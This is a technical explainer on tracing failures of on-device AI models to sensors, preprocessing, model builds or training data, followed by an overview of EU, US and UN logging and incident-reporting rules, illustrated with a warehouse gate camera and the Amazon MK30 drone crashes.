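A reference pipeline that starts from the stored frame cannot reveal a fault already in that frame. Experiments by Cidon and colleagues show how much the camera can matter. After comparing the five phones, they varied one step at a time. The table shows how often different versions of the same picture led to both correct and incorrect answers.

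| What differed | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| The whole phone | 14 to 17% |
| Software that turned raw sensor data into a picture | 14.1% |
| File format | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality setting | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system, with identical image files | 0.64% |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Phones don't give access to their full image processing, so Cidon and colleagues got the 14.1% figure by processing the raw files with Adobe Photoshop and the free program ImageMagick instead. The result shows that image processing can change many answers, but the processing may differ more or less between phones than between these two programs.

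They traced the last 0.64% to JPEG decoding. Two of the five phones in that test gave slightly different results from the other three, and hashes of the loaded pictures showed that those two had decoded the JPEG files differently. With PNG files, which store pixels without loss, all five phones gave the same answers. An engineer can compare hashes of the decoded pictures on any device, and if they match, the difference must arise after decoding.

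The processor can still be at fault. Rane cites a 2026 experiment by Shin that ran one model on seven classes of hardware. At full precision the top answers matched on all seven, but the 8-bit answers were identical only on hardware that used the same integer routines.

Retraining the model can sometimes compensate for a fault in the sensor. After ordinary further training on photos from a Samsung phone, an image classifier gave inconsistent results between that phone and an iPhone for 7.2% of pictures. Adding ten iPhone photos per class and training the classifier to process matching photos in similar ways reduced this to 4.2%. A manufacturer that can't replace thousands of cameras could use this approach.

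### Naming the corruption on the device

For devices that can't transmit images, Ghanathe and Wilton designed DEBUG-HD to identify the type of damage to the input, such as blur, fog or noise.

DEBUG-HD takes the output of a middle layer that the main network has already computed, which is 256 numbers for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. DEBUG-HD multiplies these numbers by a stored matrix of +1s and −1s to get 300 new values and keeps only the sign of each. It then compares the resulting pattern of signs with one stored pattern per type of damage and chooses the one that differs in the fewest positions. At one bit per value, the matrix takes up 9.6 KB and the 19 stored patterns about 0.7 KB.

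Methods of this kind, called hyperdimensional computing, normally use a random matrix and more than 10,000 values, which is too many for a microcontroller. Ghanathe and Wilton instead train a small neural network on a larger computer and keep only the signs of its weights as the matrix. With 300 values, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42% to 68%.

| Data | Types of damage | Correct first choice | Correct type among the top three |
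|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19 | 68% | 95% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 15 | 78% | 95% |
| Spoken commands | About a dozen | 45% | 67% |

The top three are often enough to tell a technician what to check. Some confusions are also harmless, because two kinds of blur may both require cleaning or refocusing the lens. When Ghanathe and Wilton cut the CIFAR-10 list from 19 types to 12 by removing similar ones, accuracy rose from 68% to 79%.

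DEBUG-HD's main restriction is that the developer has to list the possible types of damage in advance. DEBUG-HD always chooses one of them, even if the real cause is something else. Build 1.4 at the warehouse turns black into mid-grey, which resembles fog or low contrast, so DEBUG-HD might well report fog, and staff would clean the lens unnecessarily. It would also name a type of damage if the picture were fine and a kernel were faulty.

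The image tests used only the most severe level of damage, and slight dirt would probably be harder to identify. DEBUG-HD also runs only after another program has detected a drop in accuracy. Ghanathe and Wilton simulated this trigger using the correct answers, which a camera above a gate doesn't have.

### Finding what failing devices have in common

If the same fault affects many devices, an operator can look for a condition they share. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this for phones. It looks for *drift*, meaning that inputs have come to differ from the training data. After each forward pass, the phone marks the input as drifted if the model's highest probability is below 0.9. The phone sends the result to a server, along with details such as the time, place and device, and the server can add others, such as the weather.

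Hao and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a log of five entries from an app that identifies animals:

| Device | Weather | Place | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Clear | Helsinki | No |
| 21 | Clear | New York | No |
| 21 | Clear | New York | Yes (false alarm) |
| 21 | Snow | New York | Yes |
| 42 | Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

For each condition, and for combinations of up to three conditions, Nazar calculates a *risk ratio*, which is the share of entries with the condition that show drift divided by the share of entries without it that show drift. Both snow entries show drift, compared with one of the three others, so the ratio for snow is 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3. Two of the three New York entries show drift, compared with one of the two from Helsinki, so the ratio for New York is ⅔ ÷ ½ ≈ 1.33.

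New York still looks suspicious, but partly because it snowed there. Nazar therefore changes the drift mark to "no" for all snow entries and recalculates. Only one of New York's three entries now shows drift, below the required 51%, so Nazar drops New York and keeps snow. It also merges overlapping conditions into the broader one, so "snow in New York" becomes part of "snow".

Combining many entries compensates for an unreliable detector. The detector's F1 score was only 0.73 on an equal mix of normal and altered pictures. Yet when Hao and colleagues added artificial rain, snow and fog to animal photographs, Nazar grouped the pictures perfectly by cause in seven of eight scenarios. In the eighth, which had only snow, it scored 0.874 out of 1. The analysis took 46 seconds on average. But in these tests every picture from a rainy day had the same kind of artificial rain, so the logged weather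 matched the cause unusually well.

Nazar then adapts the model to each cause, so accuracy drops if the diagnosis is wrong. A model adapted to fog got 66.7% of foggy pictures right, but only 16.4% of pictures with other kinds of damage and 26.8% of normal ones.

Nazar can find only conditions that someone has logged. Hao and colleagues give the example of lenses from one manufacturer that distort the picture. If the log doesn't include the lens maker, Nazar may attribute the distortion to a phone model or a location instead. An operator of warehouse cameras should therefore log the build identifier and the batch of each camera module. Nazar also misses errors the model makes with high confidence, because it doesn't mark them as drift. A shared condition is only a correlation, so the engineer should confirm that it is the cause by replaying an affected input.

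### An order for ruling out causes

An engineer can save time by first running the stored raw frame through the complete reference pipeline. If the reference output is correct but the device's was wrong, the fault arose after the frame was captured, and the sensor is probably not the cause. If both are wrong, the likely causes are the sensor, the surroundings and the trained model. The engineer can then work through the following checks, using the same input for both sides of each comparison.

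1. **Repeatability.** Replay the frame on the device. If the score differs from the log, look for something that changes between runs, such as a memory error or an unstable power supply. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) simulated brief hardware faults in one layer at a time and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely between layers, so a good result on one repeat does not rule them out.
2. **Sensor.** Put a camera known to work in the same place and run its frame through the same build. If the answer is now right, check the original camera's lens, settings and image processing. If both cameras produce the same poor picture, check the lighting and the surroundings.
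3. **Preprocessing.** Process the raw frame with the device's code and with the training code, and compare the numbers that enter the model. Test colour order, scale, resizing and rotation separately.
4. **Conversion.** On a workstation, give the correctly preprocessed frame to the original model and to the converted one, using reference kernels. A jump at one layer suggests a bad scale or a faulty operation. Small differences everywhere and a score near the threshold suggest ordinary rounding.
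5. **Runtime.** Run the converted model on the device and compare it with the result from the reference kernels. Check how the app reads the output as well. Rane warns that LiteRT's 8-bit models can return integers, which are meaningless as scores until the app applies the scale and zero-point.
6. **Trained model.** Suspect the model itself if the original, full-precision version still gets a clear, correctly preprocessed frame wrong.

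For the fifth check, a second camera with the same build and hardware can replace the workstation. The two cameras should produce identical integers in every layer, so each needs to report only a four-byte checksum per layer, or 120 bytes for a 30-layer network.

The engineer should replay the frame after every repair, because one fault can hide another, as it did for the agent in Li and colleagues' tests. At the warehouse, the reference pipeline gives the worker a score of 0.87. If correcting the pixel range raises the camera's score only from 0.31 to 0.60, the gate stays open for this worker, but something after preprocessing is still wrong and could make the camera miss the next worker.

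## How is a failure traced to a version or to training data?

An engineer who knows that the fault is in the preprocessing or the trained model still has to find the change that introduced it. The operator needs to know this to judge which other devices are affected. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Preserve the device and copy what it recorded.
2. Identify the build that was running at the time of the failure.
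3. Replay the recorded input until the failure recurs.
4. Compare versions to find the one in which the failure first appears.
5. Trace the faulty behaviour to the code or training data behind that version.
6. Change only the suspected cause and replay again.

The warehouse case was easy because it involved only two builds, which differed in one file. A product sold for a few years may have had dozens of builds, each with several changes and some with a retrained model.

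### Preserving the device and reproducing the failure

People trying to help can destroy evidence within minutes, for example by wiping the lens. An automatic update can replace the faulty build overnight, so staff should disconnect the camera from the network but leave the power on. The engineer photographs the mounting, notes how far off the device's clock is, and copies the RAM before the flash. On many microcontrollers, switching off read protection also erases the flash, so the maker has to provide another way to export the log before selling the device.

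The build identifier in the log shows what was running when the gate closed, which may differ from what is installed now. The engineer looks it up in the provenance record, loads that build onto an identical camera and replays the raw frame. If the score matches the logged one, the engineer can start looking for the change that caused the failure.

If the score doesn't match, the failure may have depended on the state of the device. RecallCheck's *Kitty Hawk Heaviside2*, a copy of an NTSB record, describes such a case. On 17 October 2019, an uncrewed Kitty Hawk aircraft suffered substantial damage in a precautionary landing on the maker's test site. The NTSB blamed a software timing error, which occurred because the operator had not properly ended a battery-charging script before the flight. A replay on a freshly started computer would probably not have reproduced the error with any version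 of the software, because the script would not have been running. Before the first restart, the engineer should therefore also note how long the device has been on and which programs are running.

### Finding the first bad build by bisection

Bisection finds the build that introduced a fault by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Suppose an old build handles a recorded frame correctly and the 64th build after it does not. If a single change introduced the fault and the fault has persisted since, any of the 64 builds could be the first bad one. The engineer replays the frame on build 32. If that build fails, the first bad build is among builds 1 to 32; if it works, the first bad build is among builds 33 to 64.

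| Replay | Build | Result | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Correct | 33 to 64 |
| 2 | 48 | Wrong | 33 to 48 |
| 3 | 40 | Correct | 41 to 48 |
| 4 | 44 | Wrong | 41 to 44 |
| 5 | 42 | Wrong | 41 and 42 |
| 6 | 41 | Wrong | 41 |

Six replays are enough because each one halves the number of candidate builds, and 2⁶ = 64. Trying the builds in order could take 63 replays. With halving, a thousand builds would need ten. If loading a build and replaying the frame takes five minutes, the engineer has the answer in half an hour.

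Bisection identifies the faulty build, which may contain a dozen changes. If the developer stored these changes separately and the software still compiles with only some of them, the engineer can bisect again and find the responsible change in at most four more replays. The data must also be recorded before the faulty step. A maker that saved only preprocessed frames could not find the contractor's error this way, because the replay would skip the faulty preprocessing code.

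### When bisection names the wrong build

A single misleading replay can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose faulty builds fail in only 30% of replays, perhaps because the error depends on timing. A faulty build then has a 70% chance of passing a single replay, and if it passes, the engineer will search only later builds. To reduce that chance to 1%, the engineer has to require 13 correct replays in a row, since 0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01. A six-step search could then take up to 78 replays.

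Retraining or reconverting a model causes a similar problem. For example, Rane's two builds, which used different calibration images, disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. If the model is reconverted ten times and such changes are independent, the answer for a given image has about a 30% chance of changing at least once even if nothing is wrong, and a higher chance if the image is near the threshold. The engineer should therefore replay a few hundred similar frames on each build and look for a jump in the error rate.

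Bisection also assumes that a fault, once introduced, remains in later builds. If build 20 introduced the fault, build 30 removed it and build 50 reintroduced it, the search will find only one of the two builds that introduced it, and the engineer may never learn of the other.

Bisection is most misleading when a failure requires two changes. Suppose build 20 makes dark frames slightly darker, which does no harm, and build 50 raises the detection threshold, after which the camera misses people at dusk. Bisection would identify build 50 as the cause. But undoing the change in build 20 would also have prevented the failure, so build 20 may be the better answer under the definition of a root cause as the earliest such fault.

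### The two Amazon drones

The crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in December 2024 may have involved two changes of this kind. Both drones were MK30s, which have six propellers and take off, fly and land without a pilot. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, one was returning to its pad at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on the morning of 16 December when it cut power to its propellers 66 metres above the ground. Four minutes later, the other did the same at 56 metres.

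Bloomberg reported, based on NTSB documents, that false readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to the ground, caused the software to register that the drones had landed. A software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain.

The earlier model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, one false lidar reading and two unpressed switches would have left the propellers running. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

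| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The MK30 begins customer deliveries in Texas and Arizona, without squat switches |
| 16 December 2024 | Two MK30s crash in Oregon during tests of new software |
| 17 January 2025 | Amazon pauses deliveries to change the drone's software |
| 12 March 2025 | The US aviation regulator approves the changes, some of them to the altitude sensing |
| April 2025 | Deliveries resume |

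The evidence is stronger for the software update than for the removal of the squat switches. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. It mentions neither rain nor squat switches. The claim that the switches might have prevented the crashes comes from three unnamed people. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to do what the removed switches did.

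Accounts differ on whether it was raining. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB, in its final report, found no rain in the area that day. The record lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but light rain can fall in such conditions. If there was no rain, the update is still the probable cause, but a test that only sprayed water at the sensors could miss the fault.

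The pause in January is also weak evidence about the cause. Amazon told GeekWire that the December crashes were not the primary reason for the pause, though an outsider who saw only the dates could easily assume they were. The company later said that dust in Arizona could, in extremely rare cases, lead to wrong altitude data.

Bisection over the MK30's software would have found the update but not the missing switches, because every MK30 build ran on aircraft without them. To test the hardware change, an engineer would have to replay the recorded lidar readings with simulated switches that stay unpressed and check whether the two-of-three rule keeps the propellers running. To test whether rain contributed, the engineer would run the old and new software on recordings from dry and wet flights. If only the new software fails, and only on the wet recordings, both the update and the rain contributed.

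These accounts describe a distance sensor, software that processed its readings, and a decision to stop the propellers after landing. None links the crashes to a learned model or to the MK30's perception system, which looks for a clear spot in an emergency landing. The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction" in a computer-generated summary. An investigator who trusted that label might start by searching training data that had nothing to do with the failure.

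### Comparing failure rates across a fleet

Often nobody has a recording to replay, but the operator knows how many devices failed on each version. Suppose a fleet of cameras has 12 failures in 4,000 device-days on the new version and 5 in 16,000 on the old one, where a device-day is one camera running for one day.

New: 12 ÷ 4,000 = 3 failures per 1,000 device-days

Old: 5 ÷ 16,000 = 0.31 failures per 1,000 device-days

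The ratio is 9.6. With so few failures, the first thing to check is chance. If both versions were equally reliable, each of the 17 failures would have a 20% chance of falling on the new version, because that version accounts for 20% of the device-days. The probability that 12 or more would do so is about one in 100,000. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

9.6 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/5)), or 3.4 to 27

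Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the new version may still be harmless. Suppose the operator installed it first in wetter regions, where water on the lens causes more failures whatever the software. Splitting the same numbers by region could give this result:

| Region | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 12 failures in 3,600 device-days | 4 failures in 1,200 device-days |
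| Dry | 0 failures in 400 device-days | 1 failure in 14,800 device-days |

In the wet regions, both versions fail once every 300 device-days, so the overall difference in their failure rates comes entirely from where the operator sent the update. Returning to the old version would not prevent any failures. The MK30's safe customer flights are similarly hard to interpret because they took place in Texas and Arizona, while the crashes happened in Oregon in December.

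Splitting the data helps only with differences that the operator has thought of and logged. The 12 failures could also come from one camera with a loose cable, so the operator should count failing devices as well as failures. The new version might also detect and report errors that the old one missed.

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. If the operator installs the new version on a randomly chosen half of the cameras in each region, weather and camera age will usually be similar in both groups. With 100 cameras per group, each group accumulates 2,000 device-days in 20 days. At the rates above, the operator would expect about 6 failures in one group and fewer than 1 in the other.

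Nobody should run such an experiment with a version that may close a gate on people. If the device has enough memory and computing time, it is safer to run both versions on the same frames and let only the trusted one control the gate. The log then shows where the two versions disagree under identical conditions.

### Searching past runs for the settings that cause a failure

Bisection needs an ordered series of versions. A maker may instead have many runs of its build process with different combinations of settings, and some of those runs may have produced faulty models. Lourenço, Freire and Shasha (2020) designed *BugDoc* for this situation, to search past runs for settings that explain the failures and start new runs to test those explanations.

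Its simplest method, called Shortcut, begins with a failed run and a successful run that differ in every setting. It copies the successful run's settings into the failed one, one at a time. If the run still fails, the setting did not matter and the new value stays. If the run now succeeds, BugDoc puts the old value back. Here is an invented example for the warehouse camera:

| Setting | Failed run | Successful run | Result after copying | Final value |
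|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | 2.1 | 2.0 | Succeeds | 2.1 |
| Calibration pictures | Day | Day and night | Still fails | Day and night |
| Kernels | Optimised | Reference | Succeeds | Optimised |
| Resizing | Interpolation | Averaging | Still fails | Averaging |

Two values from the failed run remain, so the suspected cause is converter 2.1 together with the optimised kernels. The converter might, for example, store its scales in a form that those kernels misread. Shortcut needed four new runs, whereas trying every combination of four settings with two values each would take 16. With 20 such settings, Shortcut would need 20 runs instead of about a million.

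Shortcut can go wrong when there are two independent causes. A copied setting may fix the first fault but trigger the second, so the run still fails and BugDoc discards the original setting that caused the first fault. A variant makes this less likely by repeating the procedure with several successful runs. Another method fits a decision tree to all past runs, finds combinations of settings that always failed, and tests them with new runs.

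Lourenço and colleagues compared BugDoc with earlier tools on artificial pipelines with planted causes of failure and on several real pipelines, including one that trained an image generator, and found BugDoc more accurate. They did not test it on models for edge devices. It should suit the conversion stage, where a run takes minutes and a program can check the result, but it can find only causes that someone recorded as settings. It would miss a wrong line in a preprocessing file unless the file's version was one of those settings.

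### Which training examples led to the error?

If the original, full-precision model also misses the worker, the cause may be in the training photographs. Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to one answer. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once for each of the 41,200 photographs in the camera's dataset, leaving out that photograph and measuring the change.

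Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that avoids the retraining. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. If z is a training example, z′ is the frame under investigation and n is the number of training examples, removing z changes the loss on z′ by about

(1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is a gradient, a list of how the loss would change with each weight. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the weights affect the training loss in combination. A positive result means the example helped, because the loss would rise without it.

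The calculation is demanding because H is so large. The person detector has about 300,000 weights, so H has 300,000², or about 90 billion, entries and would take 360 GB at four bytes each. Software therefore approximates the calculation without storing H.

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues published in 2020, does without H. It uses checkpoints from training and adds up the products of two gradients:

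T(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ × ∇L(wₜ, z) · ∇L(wₜ, z′)

Here wₜ is the set of weights at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a model with two weights and one checkpoint, if the gradient is (2, −1) for a photograph and (3, 1) for the frame, and the learning rate is 0.1, then T = 0.1 × (2 × 3 − 1 × 1) = 0.5. A training step on that photograph lowered the loss on the frame by about 0.5. For the missed worker, the engineer would look for the photographs with the most negative values, because training on them made the model less likely to answer "person".

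TracIn is practical for small models. With five checkpoints, it needs 5 × 41,200 = 206,000 gradients for the photographs, and a workstation that computes 1,000 a second would finish in less than four minutes. None of this computation runs on the camera. But the maker must have kept several checkpoints from the training run, not just the last one, at about 1.2 MB each.

The estimates can be unreliable for neural networks. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. But the theory assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which is seldom true of a neural network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared estimates with retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on which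 test image they chose. These experiments used ordinary research models, not quantized builds from devices. An edge model has few weights but can still have dozens of layers, so its small size alone is no reason to trust the estimates.

Scores for single examples can also hide a fault that many examples share. Suppose one person labelled 300 photographs and never marked people who were partly hidden. Removing any one of these photographs barely changes the model, because it still learns the same mistake from the other 299. The engineer should therefore check what the 50 or 100 most harmful photographs have in common, such as the labeller, source or date.

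Influence scores cover only the photographs in the training set, so they can't identify missing ones. If the set contains hardly anyone in a dark coat, the examples scored as most harmful for the missed worker's frame may be correctly labeled pictures of dark, empty doorways. Deleting them would probably make the model worse. Counting the training photographs that resemble the missed worker is a better way to find such a gap.

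### From a suspicious input to a line of code

*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) combines explanations with provenance records for models trained on tables. Explanations such as influence scores and SHAP values can show which data mattered, but not how the data came to be wrong. Provenance records show how every value was produced, but an engineer has no obvious place to start in a graph of thousands of values.

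PROXAI divides the preprocessing program into steps and adds a short description to each. It runs the program, compares the table before and after every step, and stores the differences in a graph that extends the PROV standard. The graph covers whole datasets, columns, rows and single values. After training, PROXAI calculates SHAP values for the columns and uses influence functions and TracIn to find the most influential rows. The developer can then trace a suspicious column or row back through the graph, or type a question that PROXAI translates into a database query.

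The published demonstration uses census data to predict people's income. A small neural network got 99.8% of its training records right but only 30.75% of the test records. SHAP values showed that the network relied far too heavily on one column, "relationship", which describes a person's place in the family. The graph led to the line of code that had converted this column into numbers. That line read the income label by mistake, so the column contained the answer the network had to predict. After the developer corrected it, test accuracy rose to 82.54%.

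Always choosing the more common answer gets about three quarters of these records right, so the test accuracy of 30.75% before the repair means the network had learned a misleading pattern rather than failing to learn. If the faulty line of code had also processed the test records, the network would have been almost perfect on them too. The training and test records therefore probably went through different code, which is also how the warehouse camera's error arose. Comparing each column's values in the two sets might have exposed the mistake without any explanation method.

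Lazzaro and colleagues call the scenario deliberately simple. The preprocessing had only 14 transformations, and SHAP alone was enough to find the column, so the demonstration does not test how well the influence estimates work. The researchers report no test with developers, no comparison with other tools and no edge model. Tracing columns with PROXAI would suit a vibration or temperature monitor quite well. For a camera, each column would be a single pixel, so tracing rows would be more useful. The history of a misleading photograph could show who labelled it and which program cropped it.

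### Changing only the suspected cause

An engineer can easily test a suspected code change by removing it and then adding it. The engineer first reverses only that change in the failing build and replays the input, which the device should now handle correctly. The engineer then adds only that change to the last good build and checks that the failure appears. If removing the change fixes the failure but adding it doesn't cause the failure, the change is harmful only in combination with another change, as in the example of the darker frames and the raised threshold.

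Training data are harder to test because retraining alters the model even if the data stay the same. Suppose the maker suspects a lack of dark coats. It could train five models with different random seeds on each of three datasets and test them all on 200 new frames of people in dark coats:

| Training data | People missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 58 to 71 |
| Original plus 500 photographs of people in dark coats | 9 to 17 |
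| Original plus 500 photographs of people in other clothes | 54 to 66 |

These invented results would support the suspicion, because the ranges for dark coats and other clothes are far apart. The improvement could have come simply from having 500 more photographs of people if there were no third dataset, or from a lucky random seed if only one model had been trained on each dataset.

The same design can test examples that an influence method has marked as harmful. The maker removes the 100 worst, retrains, and compares the result with models trained without 100 random photographs. If both improve equally, the marked photographs were not the cause. A model that passes on the workstation must still be converted, so the engineer should replay the worker's original frame on a camera before the maker sends the new build to the fleet.

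## What records does the law require, and what if they are missing or withheld?

Few laws require the maker of the warehouse camera to save the frame or the score from the morning the gate closed on the worker. Laws that do require records usually let the maker decide what to record, and the European Union has postponed its general rules on AI logs until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

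The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires records only for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. Or it can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, which include those for toys, lifts and medical devices.

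The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | Start for Annex III | Start for Annex I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Maker | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keeping technical documents for ten years (Article 18) | Maker | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
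| Keeping logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Maker and operator, each for the logs it controls | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Explaining decisions to affected people (Article 86) | Operator | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

Articles 73 and 86 start to apply earlier, but probably almost nobody will have an enforceable duty to report or explain under them before December 2027. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system start on later dates. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

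The exemption covers whole product types, so a company that sells one camera of a given type before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. It is unclear whether a retrained model or a new preprocessing file would count as a significant change. That uncertainty may give makers a reason to put off repairs.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera that searches for faces in a crowd. Its log must contain the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The minimum doesn't include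 inputs that led to no match, so an investigator might be unable to replay a case in which the camera missed someone.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets the article broadly. It recommends an inference log, a unique identifier for each dataset version, and a run identifier that lets an engineer reconstruct how a model was produced. This is good engineering advice, but the article mentions none of these.

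The six-month rule is harder for small devices to meet. If the camera had to keep 32 bytes for every forward pass, it would need about 5 GB for six months of records. One averaged record per minute would need only 8.4 MB, which fits on a cheap memory chip. Article 12 doesn't set a logging rate, so a maker could choose the averages or record only unusual events. A log that overwrites itself every 52 minutes would be hard to reconcile with six months of retention.

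The technical documents come closest to a provenance record. They must cover firmware versions, the origin and labelling of the training data, test reports and changes over the product's life. The maker must show them to authorities on request but need not give them to the operator.

### Does the gate camera count?

A powered gate is machinery, and the Omnibus takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including logs and incident reports, to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that other Annex I products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, remain in that regime. Separate laws already covered cars and drones.

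The camera could still fall outside these requirements. Machinery law requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and a model that never changes after delivery might not count as self-evolving. The maker could also present the camera as a convenience that saves staff from opening the gate by hand, because under the Omnibus a component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks. However, the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, so the maker's description alone should not be enough to exempt the camera.

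### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require reports after an incident, but they cover different events.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
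| US crash-reporting order | Serious crash with automated driving or driver assistance in use | 5 days |
| US medical device rules | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |

The AI Act's deadlines are upper limits, and the European Commission's *Article 73* allows an incomplete first report. The maker then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. If the camera were subject to this rule, the maker could not send it a repaired build without informing the authorities first. The rule doesn't cover the operator's staff, so they could still wipe the lens.

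Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident has to lead to harm. The US medical rules also cover malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. If a heart monitor missed a dangerous rhythm while a nurse was watching, the failure could fall under the US rule without being a serious incident under the AI Act. For medical devices, the AI Act adds only a duty to report violations of fundamental rights, since the EU's medical device law covers accidents.

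Authorities have also been slow to prepare. The Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025, after its own deadline of 2 August (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft describes the duty to investigate in more detail, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. In late July 2026, the Commission had still not published the final version, and only a limited number of countries had named a national contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

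### What an affected person can ask

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an operator bases on an Annex III system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems. The operator must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

A job applicant rejected after an automated video interview could use this right. It doesn't cover the worker under the gate, because the camera isn't an Annex III system. The article also doesn't require a heat map or any other feature attribution. An operator could comply by explaining which score the system gave, who considered it and what else affected the decision. That explanation may help the applicant appeal, but it wouldn't show an engineer whether the score came from a faulty microphone.

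### Component lists under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more small devices, because it applies to most products with software and a data connection, whatever their risk. It excludes medical devices and road vehicles, which have their own rules.

From 11 December 2027, makers must draw up a machine-readable software bill of materials that lists at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components the product uses directly. For the camera, this would include the runtime but not necessarily the libraries inside it. The Act doesn't require the AI-specific fields described earlier, such as dataset hashes. Makers must show the list to market authorities on request but need not publish it. They must keep their technical documents for at least ten years or for as long as they support the product, whichever is longer.

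The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover only security, but they also apply to older products. If an attacker had changed the camera's pixel range, the maker might have had to send a warning within 24 hours. Because the contractor made the change by mistake, the maker has no such duty.

### Recorders in cars and planned changes in medical devices

The US crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not to install a recorder. It applies if the automated driving or driver assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025, extending the deadline for serious crashes from one day to five. Companies have been able to claim confidentiality for the software version and the written description of the crash, which outsiders need to compare failure rates between versions. A report can also meet the deadline and still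 mislead regulators, as Cruise's incomplete disclosure showed.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the US apply, requires a recorder in cars that keep their lane and speed automatically on motorways. The car must record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry has a timestamp, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use at that time. A note in the regulation suggests room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

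Such a log can show whether the driver or the car was in control. It would not have explained the crash in Tempe, because it doesn't include how the software classified each object. UN working groups have also been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device, in which the maker describes the planned changes to a model, how it will test them and what risks they might create. The maker can then release those changes without a new application. For example, a heart monitor's plan might allow retraining on recordings from a new sensor if the monitor still detects 95% of irregular heartbeats in a fixed test set.

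An investigator can compare a faulty update with the plan. If the maker skipped the test, the fault lies in how the maker carried out the plan. If the monitor passed the test but fails for patients with pacemakers, the test set may have lacked such patients. But the plan is optional, and it doesn't require the monitor to store the heart signal that led to a wrong answer.

### Would the required records be enough?

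Many small devices have no legal duty to log their AI at all. The table shows the position in the EU.

| Device | Duty to log under AI rules | Other record or report |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse gate camera | Through machinery law by August 2028, if high-risk | Component list |
| Camera that searches for faces | From December 2027, with minimum contents | Component list |
| Heart monitor that needs third-party assessment | From August 2028 | Medical incident reports |
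| Cold-store temperature predictor | Usually none | Component list |
| Wildlife camera on sale to the public | None | Component list, if it has a data connection |
| Device that a researcher builds for private use | None | None |

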